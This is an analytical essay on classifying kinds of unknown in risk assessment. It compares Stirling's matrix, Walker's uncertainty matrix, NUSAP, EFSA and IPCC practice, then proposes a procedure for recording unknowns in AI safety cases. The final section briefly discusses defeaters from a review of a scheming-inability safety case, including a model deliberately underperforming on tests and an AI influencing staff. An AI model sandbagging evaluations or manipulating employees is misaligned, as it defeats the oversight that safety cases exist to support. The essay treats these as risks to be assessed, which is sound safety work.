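Under uncertainty, two reasonable decision rules can give opposite advice. In a hypothetical example, a town can spend £40 million on a sea wall to stop a flood that would otherwise do £60 million of damage, but nobody has a sound basis for the probability of a flood. If the town wants the best worst case, it should build, because its largest possible loss is then £40 million instead of £60 million. If it wants to minimise regret, it should not build, because it would waste £40 million if no flood came, but would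 be only £20 million worse off without the wall if one did. An adviser can report both answers and the reasoning behind each, and leave the town to choose.

Ambiguity concerns what the outcomes mean. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, observes that much of the argument over GM crops is about what counts as harm. Some people mean damage to health or wildlife, while others mean the loss of small farms or corporate control over seed. They could agree on how far pollen will spread and still disagree about whether the spread matters. Ambiguity can therefore persist after the outcomes have occurred, when there are no probabilities left to estimate. Regulators add to it through their choice of question, because "What would be safest?" and "Is this worse than what we have now?" can have very different answers.

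Stirling also uses Nobel-winning work on rational choice to argue that analysis cannot guarantee a unique answer under ambiguity. The best-known result in that field is Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining people's rankings. Suppose three advisers rank three kinds of farming. The first puts organic first, then conventional, then GM. The second puts conventional first, then GM, then organic. The third puts GM first, then organic, then conventional. Two of the three prefer organic to conventional, two prefer conventional to GM, and two prefer GM to organic, so each option loses to another in a majority vote. Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings of three or more options breaks at least one of a few conditions that most people would accept. Stirling concludes that a definitive science-based decision is a "contradiction in terms". That goes too far, because the theorem only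 rules out a method that works for every possible set of rankings, and in many actual disputes the rankings are close enough for everyone to accept the same option.

Ignorance calls for precautions that do not depend on knowing what will go wrong. Stirling would ask how easily people could undo a decision and whether they are keeping alternatives available. Wynne adds that nobody can measure ignorance, but people can tell when there is likely to be more of it, such as when a company hurries to sell products based on immature science.

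The cells describe how people regard their knowledge and do not rank it as objectively better or worse. Stirling says that two people may reasonably put the same problem in different cells. Most real problems belong in several cells at once. In *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, Stirling proposes the old word "incertitude" to cover all four, because people often use "uncertainty" for things they have already reduced to a number.

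### Stirling's evidence

Stirling compared 63 studies that estimated the economic costs of the damage energy technologies do to health and the environment. He chose this field because its quantitative methods are among the most mature. Many of the studies gave no range of uncertainty or only a tiny one, so a minister who read only one would have seen a fairly definite ranking of technologies. Across all 63, the results differed by many orders of magnitude, and the ranges for different technologies overlapped so much that they could support almost any ranking.

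This is good evidence that individual studies conveyed far too much confidence. It is weaker evidence for the matrix, because it does not show which kind of unknown produced the spread. Analysts who estimate the cost of a power station's damage have to put a price on illness and decide which effects to include, so some of the differences probably reflect ambiguity. Others may reflect real variation between sites, since a coal plant near a city harms more people than one in a desert. An analyst could also accept everything Stirling found and publish one much wider range instead of using the matrix.

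The record of nuclear accidents raises a similar problem. Stirling reports that regulators' models put the average chance of a large release of radioactivity below one in a million per reactor per year. Chernobyl and the three meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011 imply a rate worse than one in 4,000. It may be fairer to count the Fukushima meltdowns as one accident, since they had the same cause, but the rate would still be more than 100 times what the models suggested, so the models left out something important. However, one in 4,000 is still a probability, and it is more useful than the models' estimate.

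For ambiguity, the main evidence is a project on GM crops that Unilever funded in 1999. Stirling and colleagues used multicriteria mapping to compare the views of leading science advisers. Each person scores the options against a set of criteria and gives the criteria weights. The researchers then show how the ranking of the options changes with each person's assumptions and priorities, rather than averaging the results, so that a reader can see where people disagree.

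Civil servants told Stirling that results in this form would be "absolutely no use" for making policy. The minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, eventually saw them and liked having the alternatives laid out. Her reaction suggests that some decision-makers can use plural advice even when their officials doubt it. But it is a single case, reported by one of the people who did the work, and it is not evidence that anyone made a better decision.

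Stirling gives two more examples of plural advice. The Bank of England's interest-rate committee publishes its members' differing recommendations with their reasons, and still sets a rate. The British government's 2003 scientific review of GM crops openly discussed gaps in knowledge and divergent views. Stirling, who sat on the review, found that supporters and critics of GM crops worked together better when neither side had to win. The review was unpopular with some people, and its minutes recorded covert attempts to damage Stirling's career.

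### Where indeterminacy fits badly

The matrix has no cell for indeterminacy because both of its questions are about what people know. Stirling insists that uncertainty is a state of knowledge and "not a condition out there in the world". But indeterminacy is at least partly such a condition, because the people whose behaviour will decide the outcome have not yet acted.

Suppose a pesticide is safe for farm workers who wear gloves and a mask. Toxicologists may have excellent data on workers with this equipment, so the problem seems to belong under risk. But whether workers will wear it depends on the heat, what the employer pays for, and whether an inspector ever visits. The toxicologists' figure is correct only if workers wear the equipment, and that condition may have been dropped by the time the figure reaches a minister. Wynne describes this failure as experts deleting the hypothetical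 basis of their knowledge.

A defender of the matrix could call this ordinary uncertainty, since the possible outcomes are clear and only the workers' behaviour is in doubt. That may be good enough for a forecaster, but a regulator can change the behaviour instead of predicting it, by requiring employers to supply gloves and checking that they do. Surveys of last year's workers may also be a poor guide once the rules, prices or employers change. An author who writes "uncertain" will tend to think of collecting data, when it may be better to secure the conditions on which the safety claim depends.

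Wynne's later list includes ambiguity and indeterminacy as separate kinds, which gives five in all. Indeterminacy is probably most useful as an extra label that can apply to an entry in any of Stirling's four cells, including risk.

### Two meanings of "ambiguity"

In decision theory, "ambiguity" has a different meaning, which comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. In 1961 he described two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One has 50 of each, and the other has an unknown mixture. Many people would rather draw from the urn with the known mixture, whether the prize is for drawing red or for drawing black. No single estimate of the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain both choices, because the first implies an estimate below 50% and the second an estimate above 50%.

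Ellsberg used "ambiguity" for cases like an urn with an unknown mix of colours, where people know the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for the probabilities. Knight, Wynne and Stirling call this uncertainty. Ellsberg's example involves no disagreement about what the colours mean or whether winning is good.

Suppose a report says, "The effect of this crop on farmland birds is ambiguous." A decision theorist would take this to mean that bird numbers might fall a little or a lot, and nobody can say how likely each is. The obvious response is a field trial. A reader of Stirling would think that people disagree about what counts as harm. Perhaps there will be fewer birds in the fields, but farmers will need less land and can leave more of it wild. A field trial cannot settle whether that is a good exchange, so the report's readers could spend several years and a lot of money on a trial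 that leaves the disagreement unresolved.

Specialists also confuse ambiguity with uncertainty. In *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies*, Li, Taeihagh and colleagues (2020) try to bring order to the field's vocabulary, but they define Stirling's ambiguity and his uncertainty in the same way, as agreement on the outcomes without knowledge of the probabilities. Elsewhere, they use "ambiguous risk" for cases in which people interpret a danger differently, and in a table they apply "ambiguous" to dangers whose probability and possible damage are both uncertain. Anyone who uses "ambiguity" in a safety case should define it there.

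### The Bayesian objection

Bayesian statisticians treat a probability as a degree of belief. On this view, people can assign a probability to anything they can describe, and Stirling's categories differ only in how much evidence supports it.

One argument for this comes from betting. Suppose an official is willing to sell two tickets for 40p each, one that pays £1 if the town floods and one that pays £1 if it doesn't. A customer who buys both pays 80p and collects £1 whatever happens. To avoid a guaranteed loss, the official has to set prices that add up to at least £1. If the official is also willing to buy tickets at the same prices, the prices must add up to exactly £1, as probabilities do.

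The need to decide is another reason to state a probability. If the town considering the sea wall wants the lowest expected loss, it should build whenever the probability of a flood is above two thirds, because two thirds of the £60 million loss is £40 million, the cost of the wall. Whether or not it builds, the town will act as if the probability were on one side of that line, even if it says it has no basis for a probability. If it states a figure, other people can at least challenge it.

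Bayesians can also represent the difference between good and poor evidence. Suppose two people both give a 50% probability to drawing red from a large urn. One has counted the balls and found that half are red. The other has no evidence and considers every proportion of red equally likely. They draw ten balls, putting each one back, and eight are red. The person who counted stays at 50%, while the other moves to (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75%. The two beliefs differ in how easily new evidence changes them, which is a matter of degree. Knight had already conceded that the step from counting to estimating is a matter of degree too.

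Analysts can apply the same approach to the rest of the matrix. For ignorance, they can reserve some probability for "something else", based on how often past assessments missed something. For ambiguity, they can weight each competing definition of harm and average the results.

Some researchers now want to apply these methods to AI. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want developers to write out each path from a hazard to a harm and estimate the likelihood and severity of every step. Because there is little historical data, experts would supply degrees of belief, which analysts would update as new test results arrive. A computer could then simulate each path thousands of times with different values to produce a range of results.

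Touzet and colleagues give several reasons for preferring numbers. Decision-makers can use them to compare dangers with one another and with the benefits. Analysts can see at which step AI adds most to the danger, and so where a safeguard would help most. Analysts can also say how confident they are in their estimates, and can check and correct them against incidents and experiments, which is hard to do with a word like "moderate". Touzet and colleagues do not claim that numbers are more accurate than words, and they warn that people tend to give figures too much weight, especially precise ones.

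### What survives on each side

Stirling quotes the Bayesian claim that "it is always possible to obtain a probability" and does not dispute that people can assign one. He objects to presenting one person's probability, or an average of several, as the objective answer. If one engineer gives the flood a 50% probability and another gives it 80%, each can be internally consistent. Their average is 65%, just below the two-thirds threshold for building, so the town should not build. If the town consults one more engineer, who also says 80%, the average rises to 70% and it should build. The decision then depends on which engineers the town consults, and a reader who sees only the average cannot tell that it does.

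The betting argument is also weaker than it looks. A cautious official might pay at most 40p for either ticket and sell either for no less than 60p. No combination of trades at those prices guarantees the official a loss. Consistency therefore allows a range of probabilities, and a wide range is a natural way to express Knight's kind of uncertainty. A range from 40% to 60% settles the sea wall question, but with a range from 50% to 80% the town needs a further rule, such as minimising regret.

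Outcomes missing from the list cause more trouble. To update a belief by Bayes's rule, an analyst needs to know how probable the new evidence would be under each possibility, and nobody can say how probable it would be under "something else". The rule also assumes a fixed list, so it gives no way to work out how much probability to move from the old possibilities to a newly discovered one. Derbyshire (2026) notes in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* that a risk analysis has to use the knowledge available at the time.

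Bayesians have a partial answer, which the nuclear record illustrates. A rate of one in 4,000 covers accidents from every cause, including causes that no engineer had thought of, because everyone can recognise a large release of radioactivity. Past experience can therefore support a probability for a known harm with unknown causes, but it helps much less with a harm that nobody is looking for. The experts who approved CFC gases in the 1960s never estimated the probability of damage to the ozone layer, because they had not considered that harm. A new technology also lacks a long record from which to calculate a rate.

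The Bayesian treatment of ambiguity fails for a simpler reason, which is that ambiguity differs in kind from uncertainty. A 50% probability of a flood is a belief about something that will either happen or not. Putting a 50% weight on a conservationist's definition of harm is a decision about whose concerns should count, because no future observation could show that the definition was the true one. A statistician has no special authority to make that decision.

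The Bayesians are right that the boundary between risk and uncertainty is gradual, and two careful people may draw it in different places. They are also right that calling something "uncertain" is a poor excuse for withholding an estimate. An author who can give a range should give it, along with the names of the people who supplied it and what they based it on.

Indeterminacy lies somewhere between these positions. Touzet and colleagues describe a model of phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) that treats each attempt as independent of the last. Such a model will underestimate the danger, because attackers who have failed 100 times apply those lessons to the 101st attempt. An analyst can improve the estimate by adding this learning to the model. The estimate will still depend on an assumption about what attackers will do next, and they may change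 their behaviour in response to the defences the analyst recommends based on the model.

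## The checklists and scales that environmental agencies use

Wynne and Stirling describe kinds of unknown in general terms. Staff at environmental and food agencies have to write specific assessments, usually to a deadline, and since about 1990 researchers have built forms, checklists and scales to help them record what they don't know. Most of these tools start from a number or conclusion that somebody has already decided to produce, which makes them easier to use than the general classifications but limits what staff can record.

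### The uncertainty matrix

Analysts who advise governments often rely on models, such as a computer simulation of a river. In *Defining Uncertainty*, Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003) complained that these analysts used different words for the same unknown and the same word for different unknowns. They tried to merge the existing lists into one scheme. They define "uncertainty" as any departure from complete deterministic knowledge, which includes risk and ignorance as well as uncertainty in Knight's sense.

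They describe each uncertainty by its location, level and nature. Location is the place in the analysis where it arises:

- Context: what the analysts have left outside the model, and how they and others frame the problem.
- Model: whether the equations describe the real system, and whether the software or hardware has faults.
- Inputs: data about the present system, and the outside forces that will change it.
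- Parameters: constants in the equations, which analysts often set by fitting the model to past data.
- Outcome: the combined effect of all the others on the result.

Reducing uncertainty in one location can increase it in another. A simple model with few parameters may misdescribe the system, but a complicated one may fit the past data well and still predict badly because the data were too sparse to determine so many parameters.

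Level is a position on a scale from complete knowledge to total ignorance. With statistical uncertainty, analysts can give a range and attach probabilities to it. With scenario uncertainty, they can describe what might happen but not how likely it is. With recognised ignorance, they know they do not understand the mechanism and have little basis even for scenarios. With total ignorance, they are unaware that they lack knowledge.

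The "nature" dimension in Walker and colleagues' scheme separates lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) from real variability, which may come from the weather, people's behaviour, social change or unexpected technology. They use "indeterminacy" for ignorance that no research can remove. Wynne uses the same word for outcomes that depend on how people will behave, which fits better under variability in their scheme.

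Suppose an agency has a model that predicts how much nitrate will wash into a lake in 2040. An analyst who fills in the "inputs" row might find four uncertainties:

1. Rainfall in 2040. The agency has 50 years of records, which show how much it varies.
2. Fertiliser use today. The agency estimated it from a sample of farms.
3. Fertiliser use in 2040. It depends on prices and on rules that nobody has written yet.
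4. Leaks from old manure pits. The agency knows that some pits exist but has no list of them and has never measured a leak.

The completed row contains the numbers of these entries:

| Location | Statistical uncertainty | Scenario uncertainty | Recognised ignorance | Lack of knowledge | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1, 2 | 3 | 4 | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |

The agency can improve its figure for today's fertiliser use by surveying more farms. A larger survey would do little to improve the forecasts of rainfall or future fertiliser use, and someone has to find the pits before the agency can estimate the leaks. The row does not show which entry matters most, since the pits may leak too little to affect the lake. Walker and colleagues therefore recommend a separate sensitivity analysis, in which analysts vary each input to see how much the answer changes.

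The matrix has no column for total ignorance, because nobody could fill it in. Walker and colleagues suggest that peer reviewers go through the matrix again in case the original team overlooked something. They also limited the scheme to the modeller's view, so it excludes a minister's doubts about how to weigh a clean lake against farm incomes.

### The dispute over the matrix

Norton, Brown and Mysiak (2006), in *To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined*, argued that the categories were too poorly defined to provide a common language. Some researchers use "uncertainty" for a person's doubt, while others include randomness in the world. These meanings are well established in each discipline, and new labels do not remove them.

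Their most damaging objection to the scale of levels is that certainty is a state of confidence, and a confident person can be wrong. Someone unaware of their own ignorance may feel completely certain, so the two ends of the scale can describe the same person. The forecasters who expected caesium to disappear quickly from Cumbrian grass were unaware of their ignorance, and in June 1986 they could in good faith have classed the rate of decline as a statistical uncertainty.

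Norton and colleagues also pointed out that the matrix does not connect any class of uncertainty to a method for dealing with it, and that its separate entries may encourage people to add up effects that interact. In the lake model, heavy rain might flush out the leaking pits, so the rain and the pits together could do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Walker and colleagues had also left out choices that come before the model, such as how to define a healthy lake in measurable terms, because they took the modeller's view.

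Krayer von Krauss, Walker and colleagues (2006), who included most of the original team, replied in the same journal with *Response to "To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined"*. They said that they had built the matrix for finding and communicating uncertainties, which is a separate task from calculating their effects. They had kept the definitions broad so that people from different disciplines could accept them, but conceded that this makes the scheme difficult to apply consistently. When experts used it to assess genetically modified crops, their answers varied widely, and it was hard to tell whether they disagreed about the crops or about what the terms meant. Asking experts to justify their answers would partly solve this.

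The reply answers the complaint about methods reasonably well, because later work, including the Dutch guidance, did connect the matrix to a set of tools. It does not fix the problems with the scale of levels. Krayer von Krauss and colleagues also addressed choices made before modelling, saying that a poor translation of goals into measurable quantities would appear as uncertainty about the model's structure. The problem can then be recorded on the form, but readers who see it under that heading will consult a modeller, when the disagreement may be about what people want from the lake.

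Kutej and Rass (2026) started from about 370 publications for *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* and found that frameworks still define terms differently and that practical use of the methods remains limited in many fields. They treat ignorance as a separate category because many methods assume that people can formally express at least part of what they know. But they class ambiguity as a lack of knowledge, which Stirling would reject.

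### The Dutch guidance

The Dutch environmental agency, now called PBL, included the matrix in a larger system, first published in 2003. The second edition, *Guidance for uncertainty assessment and communication* by Petersen, Janssen and colleagues (2013), begins with a checklist of six statements about a study, covering the framing of the problem, the people with a stake in it, the choice of indicators, the state of knowledge, the main uncertainties and how to communicate them. For each statement, staff tick "mostly", "partly" or "hardly", then decide whether the point needs more work and must give a reason either way.

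Staff who need more detail go on to a questionnaire with hints for each of the six topics. How far they go depends on the importance of the uncertainties and on the time and money available. The checklist is enough for a small study with minor uncertainties, but Petersen and colleagues recommend the questionnaire, a communication guide and a longer volume of detailed guidance for a large study with serious ones.

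Staff start the questionnaire before anyone has built a model. They write down how the project defines the problem, how the client defines it, and whether anyone else sees it differently. A table lists a dozen kinds of interested party, from ministries to citizens and the media, with space for the views of each. Staff must also state whether the study will leave out any aspect that may be relevant, and why. In the final report, they discuss whether including any omitted aspect would have changed the conclusions.

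If the lake study covers nitrate but not phosphate, for example, the analyst has to record the omission and the reason for it, such as the ministry having asked only about nitrate. A reader can then see that the agency has no finding on phosphate, and will not assume that phosphate levels are safe.

To look for dangers that nobody has thought of, Petersen and colleagues suggest that staff imagine the problem has turned out much worse than expected some years from now, and try to explain how that happened. If they find a plausible explanation, they reconsider their earlier judgements. Staff also give extra attention to results close to a legal limit, where a small error could reverse the conclusion.

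The Dutch version of the matrix has two more sets of columns. In one, staff rate the knowledge behind each entry as weak, fair or strong. In the other, they rate the entry's dependence on value judgements as small, medium or large. A large rating is a reason to check whether people with different values would have reached a different conclusion. Staff also mark each entry A, B or C for importance and explain it in an accompanying table. Fertiliser use in 2040 might appear as A3 in the scenario column, where "A" means crucial and "3" is the number of its explanation in the table.

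Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that filling in the form takes judgement. Whether an uncertainty counts as lack of knowledge or real variability often depends on the researcher's choice, which can decide how the assessment turns out. When asked about omissions, staff can list only the aspects that somebody has thought of, and they discuss these with the client, who may have preferred the narrower question.

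### NUSAP and the pedigree of a number

Dutch staff can use NUSAP, a notation devised by Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, to examine more closely how well founded a number is. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Scientists usually report only the first three, as in "400 tonnes, plus or minus 20%". According to PBL, the assessment is a judgement about reliability, such as "optimistic", and the pedigree describes how people produced the number.

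Suppose the agency estimates that 400 tonnes of nitrogen reached the lake from farms in 2025, give or take 20%. It took the region's fertiliser sales and used a standard formula to work out how much would wash off the fields. The assessment might be "probably too low", because the formula ignores the old manure pits. To score the pedigree, experts rate the estimate from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong) on each of four criteria. PBL provides a description for every score, and the estimate might do as follows:

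| Criterion | Judgement about the nitrogen estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy: how close is the thing measured to the thing of interest? | Sales follow the amount reaching the lake fairly well but measure something else | 2 |
| Empirical basis: how directly did anyone observe it? | The agency derived the figure from a formula | 2 |
| Method: how well accepted is the procedure? | The method is reliable and common in an established discipline | 3 |
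| Validation: has anyone checked it against independent data? | A few river samples give a weak, very indirect check | 1 |

The total is 8 out of a possible 16, which gives a strength of 0.5. An average rainfall figure from well-kept gauges might have the same 20% spread and a strength of 0.9. A reader who saw only the error ranges would trust the two numbers equally.

Analysts can plot the strength of each input against its contribution to the spread in the model's answer. Weak inputs that contribute a lot should be the first targets for more research, while weak inputs that hardly affect the answer can wait. If a strong input still contributes a lot of spread, the cause is probably real variation, which research will not reduce. *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model-Based Environmental Assessment* (van der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues, 2005) presented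 NUSAP as a way to combine the two sorts of measure.

When several experts score the same number, PBL recommends a diagram with one axis for each criterion. Green covers the area up to the lowest scores, amber covers the area between the lowest and highest scores, and red covers the rest. A wide amber band shows that the experts disagree, which an average would hide.

The strength figure can hide a low score. A number that scores 4, 4, 4 and 0 has a strength of 0.75 even if the zero means that nobody has checked it, so it is safer to read the four scores separately. A better pedigree does not guarantee a narrower range either, because, as Walker and colleagues noted, research may reveal unexpected complications. The full notation needs a number, but assessors can use the pedigree part without one. Petersen and colleagues suggest also using it for statements, such as a prediction that pollution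 will still exceed a legal limit after a new policy takes effect. In both cases, assessors need an existing result or statement to score. Nobody has estimated the leaks from the old pits, so in this example they appear only as a remark about the reliability of another estimate.

### The European Food Safety Authority's overall judgement

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the European Union on risks in food. Since 2018, all its scientific assessments have had to consider uncertainty. It published a short practical document, *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, and a longer explanation, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (both Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018).

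Assessors first define the question precisely. They then check each part of the assessment for sources of uncertainty and list them all. They estimate the combined effect of as many sources as they can, without having to put a number on each one, and describe the rest in words beside the figure. The amount of work can vary greatly, since assessors have a few days for some requests and many months for others.

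Benford and colleagues prefer to express uncertainty in numbers because people understand a phrase like "low uncertainty" in different ways. Such phrases can also imply that a risk is acceptable, which is for the decision-maker to judge. They take a Bayesian view, in which a probability expresses what the assessors who give it know at the time.

A panel on the lake might estimate a 70% to 90% probability that nitrate will exceed the legal limit in 2040, assuming that the old pits leak very little. Benford and colleagues call such a figure conditional, and want assessors to make clear that they do not know how likely other conditions are. If a newspaper quotes the probability without the assumption, readers will think the panel knows more than it does. Benford and colleagues also state that the overall figure cannot include unknown unknowns.

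EFSA's panels apply the method in different ways. For *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm*, published in February 2026, each expert chose one of three ranges of certainty (above 50%, 66% or more, and 90% or more) for selected conclusions with limited evidence, and the group then agreed on a range. For *Update of the risk assessment on emerging and novel brominated flame retardants*, published in July 2026, a panel listed the sources of uncertainty and agreed on probabilities in group discussion, which was more practical than formal interviews for so many substances. The panel gave no probability where it had reached no conclusion, so readers have to look for the largest gaps in the text rather than in the probabilities.

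Requiring a well-defined question makes the answer clearer, but the panel has to settle any ambiguity about framing before it starts. In *BSE risk posed by ruminant collagen and gelatine derived from bones*, a 2024 opinion on mad cow disease, the panel paid special attention to how it interpreted the request. That is good practice because readers can see which question the panel answered. However, the final probability doesn't reflect any disagreement about whether it was the right question.

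### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, keeps the strength of the support for a finding separate from the probability of an outcome. Its 2010 guidance gives authors a scale for each.

Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high. To choose one, authors consider how good the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how well it agrees (low, medium or high). The likelihood scale assigns words to probabilities. "Likely" means 66% to 100%, "very likely" means 90% to 100%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means 1% or less. Authors use the likelihood scale only when they can estimate a probability, but they can state their confidence without one.

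The IPCC's 2021 report uses both scales for sea level. It gives a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, with medium confidence. "Likely" leaves up to a one in three chance that the rise will be outside this range. The report adds, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres cannot be ruled out, because scientists do not understand some ice-sheet processes well enough. A single probability range would have hidden this serious possibility from an engineer designing a sea wall.

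The confidence scale combines judgements of evidence and agreement, so "medium confidence" may mean thin but consistent evidence or plentiful but conflicting evidence. Authors can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the two judgements separately. But neither scale can show that people disagree about what counts as dangerous warming, or that nobody has studied a question.

### Strength of knowledge

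In 2009, Roger Flage and Terje Aven proposed a simpler rating in *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis*. Analysts give a probability and then rate the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. Strong knowledge requires reasonable assumptions, plenty of reliable data, agreement among experts and a good understanding of how the system works. Knowledge is weak if it clearly fails any of these conditions, for example because the assumptions are major simplifications. Anything in between is moderate.

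*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies the rating to AI systems that screen job applicants. The paper first reviews 28 sets of published fairness results, 21 of which did not indicate how much the results might vary. It then re-analyses an earlier experiment in which language models ranked equally qualified applicants whose names suggested different races and genders.

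The measure was the selection rate of the less favoured group divided by that of the more favoured group. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 indicates discrimination. When one model, GritLM, chose between white and Black men, the average ratio was 0.76, and 55% of the trials fell below 0.8. The margin of error was about one percentage point either way because there was so much data.

Wilson and colleagues nevertheless rated the knowledge as weak, because the experiment greatly simplified real hiring, for instance by having no human reviewers. They also tried a threshold of about 0.67, based on statistical significance, and the share of trials that counted as discriminatory fell from 55% to 21%. They combined the two results into a statement that the probability of harm is between about 20% and 57%.

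The rating is useful here because it stops a reader from mistaking a narrow statistical margin for good knowledge of real hiring. The combined range is harder to defend because much of it comes from a choice about what counts as harm, which is ambiguity in Stirling's sense, while Wilson and colleagues attribute it to a lack of knowledge. More data would not show which threshold is right. A reader would learn more from the two results side by side, each with its definition of discrimination.

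They also propose a one-page AI Risk Report Card with space for the activity, the possible consequence, its severity, the statistical uncertainty, the strength of knowledge and an overall level of risk. They have not tested whether it helps anyone. A "weak" rating for strength of knowledge doesn't show whether the data are impossible to collect or nobody tried to collect them. Because the rating describes the state of knowledge rather than the quality of the work, a careful team studying a new danger may have to report weaker knowledge than a careless team studying a familiar one.

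### Comparing the tools

Only the Dutch guidance gives assessors a standard place to record both competing views of the problem and the reasons a study leaves something out. Stirling's matrix handles competing views well when analysts use it with methods such as multicriteria mapping, but it does not record why a question was not examined. The other tools are better at showing how far to trust an answer than whether it answers the right question. The last column gives a rough estimate of the work one assessment takes.

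| Tool | What it can record | Disputed framings | Questions nobody asked | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wynne's kinds | Risk, uncertainty, ignorance, indeterminacy and, in the later list, ambiguity | Yes, as ambiguity in the later list | Names ignorance, but has no procedure for finding or recording omissions | Little to label an unknown, but there is no set procedure |
| Stirling's matrix | Whether likelihoods, outcomes or both are problematic, with suitable methods | Yes, under ambiguity | Has a cell for ignorance, but does not record why nobody looked | Little to sort unknowns, a lot to carry out the methods |
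| Uncertainty matrix | Location, level and nature of each uncertainty | Partly, under context, from the modeller's view | Only omissions that the team or a reviewer notices | Moderate, or heavy for a detailed model |
| Dutch guidance | The same, plus importance, strength of knowledge, value judgements and the views of interested parties | Yes | Known omissions and the reasons for them; a thought experiment may reveal others | From a short checklist to a major exercise |
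| NUSAP | Spread, reliability and origin of a number; the pedigree part can also grade a statement | No, except as a poor fit between a measure and its purpose | No | Moderate for each number, more with several experts |
| EFSA guidance | A list of uncertainties and their combined effect, with the rest in words | Mostly settled when the panel defines the question | Known gaps in words; unknown unknowns stay out of the overall figure | From days to months |
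| Climate panel's scales | Evidence, agreement, confidence and, where possible, probability | No, although low agreement may hint at one | No | Little to choose a term, a lot to review the evidence |
| Strength of knowledge | How well founded a probability is | No, although experts' disagreement lowers the rating | No | Little once the assessment exists |

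## Sorting the unknowns of an AI safety case, step by step

An author can combine parts of the environmental tools, although they were not designed for AI safety cases. The procedure below starts from defeaters and draws on recent work on AI safety cases. Three of its questions come from Stirling's matrix, and the fourth comes from Wynne's idea of indeterminacy. The procedure is not an established standard, and nobody has published a trial of it.

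### Collecting the doubts

The author first lists every defeater and assumption in the case. Safety engineers already keep similar lists, called hazard logs. Feakins and colleagues describe them as a way for an organisation to track the dangers it has to reduce and link each one to the work it is doing. A register of unknowns serves the same purpose for gaps in knowledge, with one row for each unknown that records its kind, its effect on the claim and the company's response.

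Defeaters that someone has written down are easy to collect. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists about 20, half of which Google DeepMind had named itself. Assumptions are harder to find because authors often make them without noticing. In August, Barrett and colleagues looked for them in the safety case for RobotCorp, a robotics company they invented, which wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. They picked out the simplifications in the case and asked whether each was "true enough" for the decision. None of the four taken from Google DeepMind's argument passed, including the idea that oversight works as well on AI as on human employees. Three lacked evidence and became defeaters, and the team had already replaced the fourth.

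They also compared the case with British guidance on employees who harm their employer. The comparison revealed dangers missing from the case, such as an AI system that influences staff or teaches a malicious employee new skills.

Each row should contain a single doubt. One of Google DeepMind's defeaters, as the April reviewers summarise it, covers both deliberate underperformance by the model and future improvements in scaffolding. These need separate rows because they need different responses. Underperformance concerns tests that have already finished, while scaffolding improvements depend on what engineers build next year.

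The author should also ask whether anyone in the company already knows the answer. Outsiders could not tell what Google DeepMind meant by "internal deployment", but someone at the company presumably could. A sentence of explanation may be enough to resolve that kind of doubt.

### Four questions in a fixed order

The author then asks four questions about each row. The shop's chat model provides an example of each.

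1. **Do people agree on what the terms mean?** The shop claims that its model cannot give a novice "useful help" with a break-in. Two reviewers might read the same conversation, in which the model explains what a firewall does, and disagree about whether that was useful help. If people would still disagree after seeing all the facts, the label is ambiguity.
2. **Can anyone list the outcomes that matter?** A team that thought only about attacks on software did not list the danger of tricking an employee, and it may have missed others. If the list probably has important gaps, the label is ignorance.
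3. **Is there a sound basis for the probabilities?** If testers used a random sample of real customers' questions, they can estimate how often such questions get a harmful answer, and the label is risk. If they wrote the prompts themselves and do not know how a determined visitor would write, the label is uncertainty.
4. **Does the answer depend on how people or institutions will behave?** Nobody can find out today which tools visitors will connect next year, because the visitors have not decided. The label is indeterminacy.

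The order matters because an author cannot list harmful outcomes before defining harm, and cannot give probabilities to outcomes missing from the list. When a term is in dispute, the author chooses a provisional definition and continues. If the doubt disappears under that definition, the author labels the unknown only as ambiguity. If the author cannot list the outcomes, they skip the question about probabilities. The question about future behaviour applies to every row, since new behaviour can change even a well-measured risk.

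A row can have two labels. Stirling expected most real problems to belong in several cells, and allowing only one label per row would force arbitrary choices. If three labels seem to fit, the row probably contains two doubts and the author should split it. Each row also needs a date, because the answers may change when the model or its use changes.

### Matching the response to the kind

| Kind | Response | What will not be enough |
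|---|---|---|
| Risk | More tests of the same kind, or a safeguard that makes the harm rarer | Describing the danger in words when a measurement is available |
| Uncertainty | A range or bound, and a different kind of evidence | Repeating the same tests |
| Ambiguity | An open choice of definition, with the name of whoever chose it and the result under other definitions | Any amount of measurement |
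| Ignorance | Monitoring, decisions that people can reverse, a limit on the harm from any cause, and a search for missing outcomes | A precise probability for the outcomes already on the list |
| Indeterminacy | A condition that the company can enforce, and an expiry date for the claim | Data on past behaviour alone |

RobotCorp's case uses several of these responses. To address ambiguity, Barrett and colleagues replaced the undefined term "severe harm" in Google DeepMind's argument with a threshold. RobotCorp treats harm as unacceptable if it involves a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty over the lifetime of the products. A reader who finds this threshold too strict or too lax can see exactly what to object to.

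RobotCorp's claim covers three months, during which new versions of the model may appear. The company limits the claim to a stated model version, scaffold and set of permissions rather than trying to predict new versions. After any change, the agent may propose code but cannot add it to the product until the company has repeated its checks. This deals with indeterminacy by making future behaviour a condition of the claim.

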